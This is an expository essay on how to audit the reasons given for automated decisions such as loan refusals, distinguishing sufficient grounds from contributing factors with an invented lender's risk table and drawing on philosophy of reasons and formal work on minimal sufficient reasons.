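# Reasons as sufficient grounds and reasons as factors: how to audit the reasons given for automated decisions

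## What it means to give a reason for an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or largely determines, by applying a fixed procedure to recorded facts about that person. Lenders use such systems to decide whether to grant credit, employers to choose whom to interview, and schools to decide which students to accuse of cheating. When the decision goes against someone, the organisation often gives a reason, such as low savings or a short work history. Auditing such a reason means checking whether it is true. This is difficult because "we refused you because of your low savings" can mean two things, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the other.

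### From features to a yes or no

When someone applies for a loan, the lender wants to know whether they will repay but cannot yet observe it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes how lenders usually handle this. The lender gathers *features*, which are recorded facts about a person that the system uses as input, such as salary, existing debts and age. A statistical model fitted to data on past borrowers uses these features to estimate the applicant's risk of default. The system then compares the estimate with a *threshold*, the score above which its decision changes. The lender refuses the application when r(x) > t and approves it otherwise, where x is the applicant's features, r(x) is the estimated risk of default and t is the threshold.

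Things can go wrong at each step. The records may be false, for example because an applicant has changed jobs since the lender last checked, or because a court judgment in her file concerns someone else with the same name. The model may misjudge the risk for people with her features. Even when the records are true and the risk estimate is perfect, a borrower with a high salary and few debts can still lose her job and default. There is no fact for the threshold to match. It determines how many good borrowers the lender will turn away to avoid the bad ones, which Freiesleben and colleagues regard as an ethical choice the lender has to make.

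The system refuses whenever its estimate is above the threshold, so taken literally, every refusal has the same reason. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) accept that "the algorithm said no" may be a reason why the bank refused a loan, but they deny that it explains the refusal, just as "because I said so" doesn't explain to a child why there will be no second piece of candy. On their account, a reason explains only if it is at least roughly true, bears on what the person asking wanted to know, and leaves her able to act in a more informed way. To give such a reason, someone has to go back to the features and pick out the ones worth naming.

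### Justifying, motivating and explanatory reasons

The question "Why did you refuse her?" can ask for different kinds of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three. A *justifying* reason (philosophers usually call it "normative") is a fact that counts in favour of an action. A *motivating* reason is the consideration someone acted on. An *explanatory* reason is a fact that explains why the action happened, whether or not it favoured the action. The three can differ, as they do when Shakespeare's Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. His motivating reason is her infidelity, although she was in fact faithful. The explanatory reason is that he believed she was unfaithful, and nothing justifies the killing.

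Suppose a court judgment misfiled in an applicant's credit file pushes her estimated risk over the threshold for refusal. The entry explains the refusal but does not justify it, because she has never been in court.

Whether a model can have motivating reasons is disputed. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, think it can, in a deliberately thin sense. On their view, a piece of information is a system's motivating reason if it plays the right sort of part in determining the output, and the system need not be aware of it. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies that acting for a reason involves taking something to favour what one does, and that it is unclear how the internal states of an opaque model could amount to that. He prefers to speak of causes, and warns that talk of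 reasons may lead users to rely on a system too much. The dispute makes little difference to an audit of the system, because whether low savings raise the estimated risk is a question about inputs and outputs, and the answer is the same in either vocabulary. The dispute matters more when a human official makes the final decision with the system's advice, because the official has motivating reasons, and they may differ from anything in the model.

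A more practical disagreement is whether explanatory reasons are worth pursuing at all. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that people can trust a reliable system whose decisions have a good enough ethical justification, even if nobody can explain how it reaches them. Doctors, for example, prescribed paracetamol for decades without a full account of how it works. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reaches a similar view about credit decisions. The parties to a case expect a judge to give an argument from the facts and the law, not a report of which neurons fired as she decided, and Górski thinks a bank owes its applicants a similar argument.

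An auditor needs to know what actually drove a decision as well as whether it can be justified. A lender could refuse someone because of her ethnicity and then cite her low savings, which might have justified a refusal on their own. Even if they did, the lender would be lying about its reason, and an auditor could detect the lie only by knowing what drove the output. Reasons that explain a decision also often help people judge whether it is justified. Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explaining such systems aims to let people make that judgment.

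### Who wants the reason, and for what

Someone who has been refused a loan may want to seek recourse or contest the decision, and these require different information. *Recourse* means changing one's own circumstances, for instance by paying off a debt, so that a later decision comes out differently. *Contesting* a decision means arguing that it was wrong and that the decision maker should reverse it. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, someone who seeks recourse accepts that the lender judged her correctly, whereas someone who contests maintains that she would have repaid. A reason that helps with one may be useless for the other. If the reason is "You have been in your job for only two months", she can wait and apply again, but she has nothing to dispute if the date is right.

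The person affected may also want a reason when she has no remedy. *The Case Against Explainability (2023)* connects giving reasons with respect for people as autonomous agents, and points out that the public can use reasons to criticize a decision even when it cannot be appealed, as with the decisions of a supreme court. Whether or not she has a remedy, she will want an explanation of her own case. *The explanation dialogues (2025)* showed experts a refused loan application with several kinds of explanation. The experts preferred explanations of the single case to descriptions of the system in general, which they found less clear.

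The decision maker's interests are more mixed. A lender or public body may have a legal duty to state reasons, and it also benefits from stating them because people accept reasoned decisions more readily. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) used an experiment with 4,250 participants and three kinds of public decision, and found that giving reasons made decisions seem fairer. Staff also need to know the system's reasons to do their jobs. Baum and colleagues imagine a personnel manager who puts an applicant in his top three and then finds that the hiring system left her off its list. Unless he can see what the system relied on, he cannot tell whether it detected something he missed or is biased, so his decision will be arbitrary either way. But the organisation has little incentive to give out evidence that someone could use against it, so a vague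 reason that placates the applicant and commits the organisation to nothing would often suit it best.

Before measuring anything, an auditor needs a claim precise enough to be false. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows why. It compares published criteria for judging whether an explanation matches a model's behaviour, and proves that some of them can rank the same two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. It attributes this to the criteria testing different claims, not to faulty instruments. An explanation that merely lists some features could mean either that the output depends on those features or that they are enough to support it.

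### Enough for the decision, or counting towards it

That ambiguity is the subject of everything that follows, and it helps to have a name for each side of it.

A *sufficient ground* is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. *Unifying Formal Explanations (2026)* gives the strict version for a model, in which a set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values keeps the output the same for all possible values of the other features. If the law forbids a lender to contract with minors, then "he is seventeen" is a sufficient ground for refusing an applicant, whatever his salary or savings.

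A *factor* is a fact that counts for or against a decision, or makes it more or less likely, without settling it. When a lender explains a refusal by saying "Her income is on the low side", it is normally citing a factor, and does not mean that it refuses everyone with that income.

Freiesleben and colleagues draw this contrast between sufficient grounds and factors, which goes back to older philosophical work on reasons, in asking how people can contest automated decisions. They base their analysis on sufficient grounds and discuss factors only in a footnote, because they doubt that anyone can state factors as general rules. In an ordinary refusal letter, "because of your savings" could mean either, and the writer may never have considered which they meant.

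Calling a set of facts a sufficient ground for denial implies that everyone who shares those facts would also be denied, so a single approved applicant who shares them refutes the claim. Calling a fact a factor in the denial doesn't imply this, but it does involve a comparison, because a fact can only raise or lower a risk relative to some alternative. The *comparison case* is the real or imagined person against whom one measures the effect, and letters that name a factor seldom mention one.

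The contrast applies to justifying reasons as well as explanatory ones. Someone who thinks a very high salary ought to secure a loan treats it as a sufficient ground for approval. On reflection, most people would probably say only that it ought to count in the applicant's favour, because heavy debts could outweigh it.

### An invented lender

The difference is easier to see in an example with an invented lender and invented figures. The lender records three yes/no features of each applicant: low savings, a new job, and past arrears (having ever fallen behind with payments). It refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default exceeds 20%. The third column shows how many applicants in every 1,000 have each combination of features.

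| Features | Estimated risk of default | Applicants out of 1,000 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 5% | 400 | Approve |
| Low savings only | 10% | 150 | Approve |
| New job only | 12% | 120 | Approve |
| New job and low savings | 24% | 80 | Refuse |
| Past arrears only | 26% | 60 | Refuse |
| Arrears and low savings | 40% | 60 | Refuse |
| Arrears and new job | 16% | 70 | Approve |
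| All three | 30% | 60 | Refuse |

The lender approves 740 applicants and refuses 260. Real credit models use many more features, but this one is small enough to check by eye and still has two awkward properties that larger models share.

Two features can together lead to a refusal when neither would alone. Low savings alone give an applicant a 10% predicted risk of default, and a new job alone gives her a 12% risk, both well below the lender's threshold. An applicant with both has a 24% risk, which is above the threshold, so the lender refuses her.

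A new job also raises the estimated risk for some applicants and lowers it for others. Among applicants with no arrears, it raises the risk from 5% to 12% or, where savings are low, from 10% to 24%, as one would expect, because new jobs are easier to lose than old ones. Among applicants with arrears, it lowers the risk from 26% to 16% or, where savings are low, from 40% to 30%. This would make sense if most applicants with both arrears and a new job fell behind while they were unemployed, since they now have wages again. Applicants with arrears and no new job have more often fallen behind for a reason that still applies.

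Such reversals can also occur in hiring. In an example from Baum and colleagues, an applicant has excellent grades, speaks a foreign language and has worked abroad. Each of these is a reason to hire her, but the system treats the combination as a reason against hiring her because it has detected that people with all three tend to leave quickly for better jobs.

Ana, for example, has low savings, a new job and past arrears. Her estimated risk is 30%, and the lender writes to tell her it has refused her application "because of low savings".

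If Ana takes this to name a sufficient ground, she will understand it to mean that the lender refuses every applicant with low savings, so nothing about her job or payment record could have made a difference. Read this way, the statement is false. Of every 1,000 applicants, 350 have low savings, and the lender approves the 150 of them who have neither a new job nor arrears.

Suppose instead that the lender meant to name a factor. The natural comparison is then an applicant who is just like Ana except that her savings are not low. That applicant has arrears and a new job, her estimated risk is 16%, and the lender approves her. Low savings added 14 percentage points to Ana's estimate and pushed it over the threshold, so the statement is true.

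If Ana has a neighbour with low savings and a loan from the same lender, she may well conclude that the letter was dishonest. The lender could show her the 16% and correctly reply that it was not.

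## Deciding which claim a stated reason makes

The lender's letter to Ana is true if it names a factor but false if it names a sufficient ground. The auditor has to settle which is meant before testing anything, because a lender who can choose after seeing the results can always choose the meaning that makes the letter true. Asking the lender which it meant helps, but each term covers more than one claim. Philosophers of law and of action have disagreed about both ideas for decades, and their disagreements show what else the auditor has to ask.

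### Grounds that settle the decision

The legal philosopher Raz, in *Reasons* (2007), uses the term *complete reason* for all the facts that an explanation needs, with none of them redundant. People usually state only part of a complete reason. Suppose one person says that a man collapsed because of the heat wave, and another replies that he would not have collapsed if the air had been less humid. On Raz's account, the two agree about the explanation but cite different parts of it. They would have rival explanations if the second person had said that a bullet struck him.

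The lender could defend its letter to Ana in the same way. Low savings alone do not guarantee a refusal, but low savings and arrears together do, because the estimated risk is then 40% without a new job and 30% with one. "Because of low savings" might therefore be shorthand for "because of low savings and arrears". An auditor should then ask the lender to write down the whole ground. Until it does, the case of Ana's neighbour, who got a loan despite low savings, cannot refute the stated reason, because the lender can always reply that some fact it did not mention was also part of the ground.

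Raz has reservations about his own term because he doubts that anyone can list the facts so fully that no further fact would add to the explanation. This is less of a problem for a system with three recorded features and a fixed threshold, where whether a given set of features guarantees refusal has a definite answer. The problem returns when people can intervene. If the lender's staff can approve long-standing customers by hand, then low savings and arrears guarantee the system's output but not the lender's decision. Raz points out that any explanation of why someone ought to do something needs a *closure* statement that nothing relevant has been left out. Anyone who claims a sufficient ground therefore also claims that nothing else could have changed the result, and that is often the easiest part to disprove.

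The legal scholar Frederick Schauer reached a similar conclusion by a different route in "Giving Reasons" (1995). He argued that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. If a lender says "We refused Ana because her savings are low", its reason applies to everybody whose savings are low, so the lender commits itself to deciding like cases in the same way. "We refused Ana because she is Ana" gives no reason because it applies only to her. The maxim that one should treat like cases alike is nearly empty by itself, as Schauer complains in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, because someone has to specify how the cases are alike. A lender that cites savings has done so. Sherwin, discussing Schauer's work in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, likewise argues that judges make general rules when they state reasons from which people can deduce later outcomes.

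Schauer thought, however, that strong enough considerations could override the commitment. If the lender approves someone else with low savings, it has to explain the difference, but it has not necessarily misled Ana. A judge can also bear in mind a reason she has given when she decides the next case, whereas the lender's letter to Ana does not affect how its model scores the next applicant. If the letter states a rule that the model does not follow, the lender has to change either the letter or the model.

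Freiesleben and colleagues define a *reason rule* as one under which a person whose features meet certain conditions gives the lender sufficient grounds for one decision over the other. Their proof assumes that this holds without exception. But the rule concerns the decision that the person's features *warrant*, given her true risk and the lender's threshold, rather than the decision the system makes. "A very high salary is enough for a loan" could be correct about whom the lender ought to approve even if a badly fitted model refuses some high earners. An auditor therefore has to ask whether a sufficient ground is enough to produce the decision or to justify it.

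Freiesleben and colleagues refer to a 1975 article by Raz for the idea that people justify decisions by citing aspects of the case. Raz's later account supports this idea only conditionally, because the aspects people cite are usually only parts of a complete reason. They become sufficient grounds once someone has filled in the rest.

### Considerations that count without settling anything

Many philosophers begin with a more modest idea of a reason. Thomas Scanlon, whom Kauppinen quotes in *Favoring*, thought that every attempt to explain what a reason is leads back to "a consideration that counts in favor" of something. Other reasons can outweigh a reason of this kind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* (2025), Sarah has promised to visit her mother but would find it more restful to stay at home. Both facts count, but if she is only a little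 tired, her promise outweighs her need for rest. On a standard version of this weighing model, an option is permissible if no alternative has weightier reasons in its favour, and required if it is the only permissible option.

A reason can count in favour of an outcome even when other reasons outweigh it. For example, a lender refuses an applicant with a new job, low savings and no arrears, whose estimated risk is 24%. With arrears, the estimate would have been 30%, so her clean payment record counted in her favour, but other facts outweighed it.

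Snedegar (2019), in *Competing Reasons*, contrasts outweighing with two other ways a reason can fail to prevail, undercutting and exclusion. A promise to buy someone lunch is normally a reason to buy it, but if they forced you to make the promise, it may be no reason at all, because the coercion *undercuts* it. An *excluded* reason remains a real consideration but should be left out of the decision. For example, a father who has promised to choose his daughter's school purely on the quality of its teaching should ignore the fees. In a credit decision, if the arrears in Ana's file belong to someone else with the same name, the mistake undercuts them. If the law forbids a lender to consider an applicant's marital status, that status is excluded even if it would help to predict default. An auditor who finds that some fact made no difference to a decision should ask which of these things happened,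 because the lender may have considered the fact fairly or ignored it.

"Sufficient reason" in ethics means something different from the sufficient ground an auditor needs. *Where Reasons and Reasoning Come Apart* explains that there is "sufficient" reason for a response when the reasons taken together permit it, and "conclusive" reason when one ought to respond that way. Suppose you can save a child from a burning building only by suffering severe burns. Most people think you may go in and may also stay out, so an ethicist can say that you have sufficient reason for either choice. A sufficient ground in the auditor's sense guarantees the decision, and one set of facts cannot guarantee both a refusal and an approval. When a lender's ethics adviser reports that there was "sufficient reason" to refuse Ana, the adviser may mean only that refusing her was acceptable.

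### Counting against a loan and counting for a refusal

Refusal letters usually list what counted against the applicant. Snedegar (2018), in *Reasons for and reasons against*, denies that reasons against an option are simply reasons for its alternatives, so what counts against lending may not count for refusing. His later paper gives the example of choosing between a blue, a red and a green shirt. The blue shirt is boring, which is a reason against wearing it. If the green shirt is even more boring, the blue shirt's dullness is no reason to wear the green one. If it is a reason to wear the red one, Snedegar thinks that is *because* it is a reason against wearing the blue one.

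Tucker (2022), in *Weighing Reasons Against*, replies that when we compare options two at a time, a reason against one is always a reason for the other, and vice versa. He thinks the two descriptions report a single fact with a different emphasis, as "Joe is taller than Jack" and "Jack is shorter than Joe" do. In the choice between a blue shirt and a red one, the dullness of the blue shirt counts against blue and for red. In the choice between blue and green, it gives green no advantage. Snedegar also accepts that comparisons between pairs determine which options are permissible, so he and Tucker disagree less than it first appears.

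If a lender can only approve or refuse, an auditor can ignore this dispute. But suppose the invented lender also offered half-size loans. Ana's low savings might make the full loan too risky and leave the half-size loan within the limit. Her savings would then explain why she did not get the full loan, but not why she got nothing. Both philosophers would want to know which alternative the lender had in mind. Snedegar, in *Reason Claims and Contrastivism about Reasons*, makes alternatives part of what a reason is, so a fact may be a reason for an action relative to one set of alternatives but not another. What else the lender could have done with Ana's application is a separate question from the comparison case, which is the sort of applicant the lender is measuring her against.

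Tucker also distinguishes two kinds of weight a reason can have, which matters to anyone hoping to change a lender's mind. *Justifying weight* makes an option permissible, while *requiring weight* makes the alternative impermissible. In his example, Liv can throw herself on a grenade and save five soldiers, or stay in safety and let them die. On the usual view, the value of her own life makes it permissible to stay but does nothing to make the sacrifice wrong, so it has justifying weight but no requiring weight. Tucker illustrates this with invented numbers, giving Liv's life a justifying weight of 1,000 and a requiring weight of 0, and the soldiers' lives 500 of each. The sacrifice is permissible because the justifying weight of the soldiers' lives (500) exceeds the requiring weight of Liv's life (0), but it is not required because the requiring weight of their lives (500) is less than the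 justifying weight of hers (1,000).

A lender's concern for its own profits may work like Liv's concern for her life. It could permit the lender to turn down a risky borrower without making it wrong to accept her. A law against lending to minors, by contrast, makes it wrong to accept a minor. "Your low savings counted against you" could therefore mean either that the lender was allowed to refuse Ana or that it had to. If it was allowed to but didn't have to, she can still ask it to use its discretion.

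### The footnote and its three ideas

In their footnote on factors, Freiesleben and colleagues cite Snedegar's 2018 paper for the view that reasons push a decision in a given direction. On their account, a good reason is a factor whose presence makes it more probable that the unobserved fact matches the decision. In a refusal, the unobserved fact is that the applicant would default.

Snedegar does not hold that view. His paper is about how reasons compete to determine what someone ought to do, not about what makes default more probable. The definition in the footnote is closer to the one Kearns and Star defend in *Reasons as Evidence* (2009), where a reason to do something is simply evidence that one ought to do it.

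Their standard example is a man standing in the street with his foot trapped under the wheel of his car. His pain is a reason to help him, and it is also evidence that you ought to. Kearns and Star argue that treating reasons as evidence explains how some reasons can be stronger than others, which is mysterious if "counting in favour" has no further explanation. On their view, a reason's strength depends on how much it raises the probability that you ought to act. The man's agony raises it a lot, and his offer of five pounds for help raises it a little. If someone else offers you five pounds to leave him there, his agony outweighs the offer because it makes "you ought to help" more probable than the money makes "you ought not to".

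On the footnote's definition alone, evidence that Ana will default is not yet evidence that the lender *ought* to refuse her. But in the same paper, Freiesleben and colleagues also call a decision normatively correct when it matches the unobserved fact, so the correct decision is to lend to those who would repay and refuse those who would not. If the lender ought to make the correct decision, then whatever raises the probability of default raises the probability that the lender ought to refuse by the same amount, and the footnote's factors are reasons in Kearns and Star's sense.

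Even a feature that helps predict default may not justify refusing a loan when the lender has obligations besides predicting well. For example, ethnicity may help predict default in a society where some groups have had worse chances than others, but that does not show that a lender ought to refuse members of those groups. Freiesleben and colleagues themselves point out that a model can discriminate by relying on features that do predict the outcome.

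Kearns and Star's view is also controversial. They discuss a thirsty man about to drink from a glass, blamelessly unaware that it contains poison. He has evidence that he ought to drink, but philosophers disagree over whether he has a reason to. Other critics imagine a guru whose advice is always right. The guru's word is excellent evidence of what you ought to do, but it hardly seems to make the action right. Schneider (2026), in *Reasons as Evidence and the Asymmetry Charge*, argues that reasons and evidence about what one ought to do play different parts in deliberation.

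The fact that three other lenders have refused Ana is evidence that she would default, and a model might well use it. Ana could reasonably object that these refusals give the lender no reason of its own to refuse her, because the other lenders must have relied on something about her, and she wants to know what that was.

### Justification, evidence and influence

"Low savings counted towards the refusal" can thus mean that low savings helped to *justify* the refusal, that they were *evidence* that Ana would default, or that they *influenced* the system's output. Different findings would refute each claim.

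| What "counted towards" means | The claim about Ana | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Her low savings made it more acceptable to refuse her | An ethical or legal argument that savings should carry no weight in such a case |
| Evidence | People like her default more often if their savings are low | Repayment records that show no such difference |
| Influence | The system gave her a higher risk because it had low savings on record | A rerun with higher savings that gives the same risk or a higher one |

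Each claim can be true without the others. A model fitted to too few borrowers may add ten points to the estimated risk of everyone with a new job, even though they repay as reliably as anyone else. A new job then has influence without being evidence of default. A long gambling history may be evidence of default but have no influence, because the lender never records it. A seventeen-year-old's age justifies refusing him a loan in a country that bans lending to minors, even if he would have repaid it.

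Evidence and justification also behave differently when the considerations balance. Several philosophers, including Berker (2018) in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, stress that the norms for belief differ from those for action. If the evidence that Ana will repay exactly matches the evidence that she won't, most philosophers would say that the lender should suspend judgement about whether she will. It cannot suspend the decision in the same way, because not deciding leaves her without the money, much as a refusal would. The lender has to decide on some basis other than the evidence, such as how much it minds losing money or turning away good customers.

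Influence is the easiest of the three to test, since the auditor needs only the system and a set of inputs. Evidence is harder to test than it looks. The invented lender refuses everyone with both low savings and arrears, so while it follows this rule it will collect no repayment records for such people and cannot learn from its own customers whether it is right about Ana.

The footnote draws on all three ideas. Factors that "push" a decision sound like influences, Snedegar's reasons are justifications, and the formal definition is about evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues name a kind of feature attribution as the most promising method for auditing factors, and it measures influence. Combining these ideas need not be a mistake. Their general strategy is to compare people's beliefs about good and bad risks with the model's behavior, in the hope that a conflict will expose a mistake in the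 model. That strategy needs both an evidential claim and a claim about influence, and it works only if the auditor distinguishes them. If a lender writes that low savings "indicate a higher risk", and the auditor shows that low savings raised the model's estimate, the auditor has confirmed the influence but hasn't tested whether low savings do indicate a higher risk.

### Can one conception replace the other?

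An audit would be simpler if factors were just parts of sufficient grounds, because the auditor could find the sufficient grounds and then list their parts as the factors. Raz's remark that people cite parts of complete reasons suggests this view of factors, and the philosopher J. L. Mackie worked out a precise version of it for causes in 1965.

Mackie imagined experts who conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not enough on its own, because a fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. It was not necessary either, because an overturned stove could have burned the house down too. But it was enough together with the other conditions, and those conditions would not have been enough without it. On this account, a cause is roughly a necessary part of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect.

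In lending, this suggestion means that a fact counts towards a refusal if it is a needed part of a sufficient ground for refusal. This works well for Ana's savings. Low savings and arrears together guarantee refusal, but neither does so alone, and her low savings did raise her estimated risk.

Ana's new job is a problem for the proposed account. A new job and low savings together guarantee refusal, but neither does so alone. The new job is therefore a necessary part of a sufficient ground that applies to Ana, so on the proposed account it counted towards her refusal. But it counted in her favour, because her estimated risk would have been 10 points higher, at 40%, if she had been in the same job for years.

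The conflict arises because a guarantee covers other applicants as well as Ana. The lender cannot drop "new job" from the ground "new job and low savings", because some people with low savings and an old job get loans. Those people have no arrears, so a new job would raise their risk, even though it lowers Ana's. The ground includes "new job" because of its effect on them.

Mackie's full account deals with this case by adding that a fact is the cause on a particular occasion only if no sufficient set that lacks it is present. This correctly rules out Ana's new job, because her low savings and arrears are enough for refusal without it. But it also rules out her arrears, because her low savings and new job are enough without them, even though her arrears raised her estimated risk from 24% to 30%.

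| Fact about Ana | Risk without it | Its effect on her risk | Needed part of a sufficient ground? | Meets Mackie's further condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low savings | 16% | Up 14 points | Yes | Yes |
| Past arrears | 24% | Up 6 points | Yes | No |
| New job | 40% | Down 10 points | Yes | No |

In Ana's case, the looser test wrongly counts the new job as a factor in the refusal. The stricter test usefully identifies the one fact whose absence would have changed the decision, but it wrongly leaves out the arrears, because a fact can count towards a decision that would have gone the same way without it.

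An auditor also cannot work out sufficient grounds from factors, because the number of points a feature adds can depend on the applicant's other features. Low savings add 5 points for an applicant with neither a new job nor arrears, 12 for one with a new job only, and 14 for one with arrears. (The view that a fact's force as a reason can vary in this way with its context is *holism about reasons*.) If each feature always added the same number of points, the auditor could add them up and see which combinations must exceed 20%. Ana's own factors, up 14, up 6 and down 10, do not show that the lender refuses everyone with a new job and low savings, and if anything they suggest that a new job helps.

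Anyone who has the lender's full table of risks can work out both the sufficient grounds and the factors, but generally cannot work out either one from the other alone. "We refused you because of your new job and low savings" is true as a statement of a sufficient ground but misleading as a list of what counted against Ana. A reader who took it as a list might put off moving to a better job until she had a loan, although changing jobs would improve her chances.

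### Questions to put to the decision maker

An auditor can determine what most stated reasons mean by asking a few questions, and should get the answers in writing before showing the decision maker any results.

1. *Would you make the same decision about everyone with these facts in their file, whatever else it contained?* A lender that answers yes is claiming a sufficient ground. One that answers no is claiming a factor, or has left out part of the ground and should now state the rest.
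2. *Can anyone override the system?* If staff can, a claimed ground may be sufficient for the output and insufficient for the decision.
3. *Whom are you comparing this person with?* The answer fixes the comparison case. Ana's risk is 14 points above that of an applicant who differs from her only in savings. Measured against an applicant with none of the three features, it is 25 points higher, and her savings are only part of the reason.
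4. *What else could you have decided?* A reason for refusing a large loan may be no reason for refusing a small one.
5. *Is this a claim about what the system did, about how such people turn out, or about what is right?* The answer determines whether the auditor needs the model, the repayment records or an ethical and legal argument. A decision maker may want to make all three claims, and then has to defend each.
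6. *Did any of the facts you listed count in the person's favour?* This catches cases like Ana's new job.

Sometimes nobody can say which claim a reason makes, perhaps because a supplier wrote the letters years ago and the lender's staff have never considered their meaning. The auditor should then test both readings, report both results, and ask the lender to adopt wording with only one reading. Ana's lender could write, "Our system estimated your risk of default at 30%, and our limit is 20%. With adequate savings and the same job and payment record, your estimate would have been 16%, and we would have approved the loan."

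## Testing whether a reason is sufficient for the decision

If the lender confirms that it meant the reason as a sufficient ground, a single exception would refute that claim. The auditor therefore needs a search that would probably find an exception if one existed.

### Searching for an exception

The search is simplest when the auditor can run the system on any input she likes. It has five steps.

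1. Write the reason as conditions on recorded features. Nobody can test "her finances were weak", but an auditor can test "low savings and past arrears".
2. Decide which other features may vary, and over what range.
3. Keep the stated conditions fixed, vary everything else, and run the system on each resulting case.
4. Look for a case that the system decides the other way. If there is one, the reason is not sufficient.
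5. If there is none, drop one condition and search again. Put the condition back if an exception appears, and leave it out otherwise. Do this for each condition in turn.

The last step removes unnecessary conditions. If low savings and arrears guarantee a refusal, then low savings, arrears and a birthday in March also guarantee one, but the birthday doesn't belong in the explanation. Removing such conditions leaves a *minimal sufficient reason*, a ground that would no longer be sufficient if any condition were dropped. One decision can have a minimal reason with two conditions and another with five, so a minimal reason isn't always the shortest.

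Ana's whole record (low savings, new job, arrears) is sufficient for her refusal, because the lender's system always gives the same output for the same input. If the auditor drops the new job, the remaining facts are still sufficient, because the lender refuses everyone who has both low savings and arrears. Neither of those facts is sufficient by itself, because the lender approves some applicants who have low savings and some who have arrears, so the auditor stops there. If she had dropped the arrears first, she would have ended with "new job and low savings" instead. Ana's refusal therefore has two minimal sufficient reasons.

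The table compares these with other reasons the lender might have given. A reason's *coverage* is the share of all cases it applies to, and its *precision* is the share of those cases that get the stated decision.

| Reason for refusal | Applicants covered, out of 1,000 | Of these, refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New job | 330 | 140 | 42% |
| Low savings | 350 | 200 | 57% |
| Arrears | 250 | 180 | 72% |
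| Arrears and new job | 130 | 60 | 46% |
| Arrears and low savings | 120 | 120 | 100% |
| New job and low savings | 140 | 140 | 100% |

Arrears are not sufficient for refusal, because the lender approves 70 of the 250 people who have them. A loan officer who sees mostly refusals in this group might wrongly conclude that they are.

### Several reasons for one decision

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) develops a theory for cases like Ana's. In the paper, a "sufficient reason" is always minimal. In its main example, a college admits applicants who have passed its entrance exam and also meet at least one of three conditions: they have applied before, have high grades or have work experience. Greg has passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are low. Passing the exam and having applied before is one minimal sufficient reason for his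 admission, and passing the exam and having work experience is the other.

The *complete reason* for a decision joins all its minimal sufficient reasons with "or". Greg got in because he passed the exam and had either applied before or gained work experience. Susan also got in, but she is a first-time applicant with high grades and no work experience, so her only minimal sufficient reason is that she passed the exam and had high grades. She does not satisfy Greg's complete reason, so the college admitted them for different reasons.

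Raz's "complete reason" was something else, closer to a single minimal sufficient reason.

Ana's complete reason is that she has low savings and either a new job or arrears. It leaves out grounds that apply only to other people, so the lender also refuses some applicants who don't meet this condition. Of every 1,000 applicants, the lender refuses the 200 who meet it and another 60 who have arrears but neither low savings nor a new job. In a later version of the theory, *On the (Complete) Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2022) describes a complete reason as a necessary and sufficient condition for why the decision was made. A reader could wrongly take this to mean that the lender refuses only people who meet Ana's condition.

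Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for decisions with exactly one minimal sufficient reason. Ana's refusal has two, so by that standard the lender should not tell her that it refused her "because of your new job and low savings". It could correctly say that it would have refused her even without the arrears, because of her new job and low savings. It could also cite her low savings, which are part of both reasons. Darwiche and Hirth call such a fact *necessary* and prove that changing one necessary fact alone always reverses the decision.

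An auditor can miss a reason by stopping too early. The rules "new job and low savings" and "arrears without a new job" together cover all 260 of the lender's refusals, so a program looking for a short list that covers every refusal could stop there. Only the first rule applies to Ana, and the list omits another reason, "arrears and low savings". Darwiche and Hirth warn against explaining decisions from such lists.

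A larger model's decision can have many more sufficient reasons. *Sufficient Reasons*, a documentation page for PyXAI, a software library that computes them, uses the example of a decision tree fitted to COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. The tree's prediction that one man would not reoffend has 25 minimal sufficient reasons. Two conditions appear in all 25, and one of these is that he is not under twenty-five. Users can weight features so that the library returns a preferred reason.

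Whoever sets the weights thus chooses which reason the person sees, and a lender could use them to keep an embarrassing feature out of its letters. The lender should therefore fix its rule for choosing before it sees any cases, and tell applicants which facts all the reasons share. The auditor should look at every sufficient reason, because she could miss bias if she saw only one. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a college that admits people who have good grades and who also either passed the exam, are male, or come from a rich town. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. Her admission was not biased, since her grades and the exam were enough. But her grades and her town were also enough, which proves that the college would treat some other pair of applicants differently only because of where they come from.

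In the COMPAS example, "not African American" appears in 7 of the 25 reasons. By the same theorem, the tree must decide differently for some pair of inputs that differ only in race. But the dataset records race in several yes/no columns, so one of those inputs might describe someone who belongs to two groups, or to none. Before calling the tree biased, an auditor would have to find such a pair in which both inputs could describe real people.

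### Which cases count

Every test of sufficiency has to settle which cases it covers. A sufficient ground must lead to the same decision whatever the other facts are, which could mean for every input the system accepts or only for files that a real person could have. For example, a model can score a nineteen-year-old who has spent twenty years in the same job. If it approves him despite low savings and arrears, those two facts are not sufficient for refusal on every input. But no such person can exist, so no real applicant could complain of being treated differently from him.

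Testing only on people who have applied to the lender creates the opposite problem. Suppose nobody with both arrears and a new job had ever applied at one of its branches. In that branch's records, arrears alone would look like a sufficient ground for refusing a loan until the first such person applied and got one.

It is best to exclude only cases that cannot occur, and to keep possible cases that have not occurred yet. The auditor should list the exclusions before testing, because a lender that can add to the list after seeing an exception can make any reason pass. Applicants with unusual files need this test more than most, since the lender's staff will have little experience of cases like theirs.

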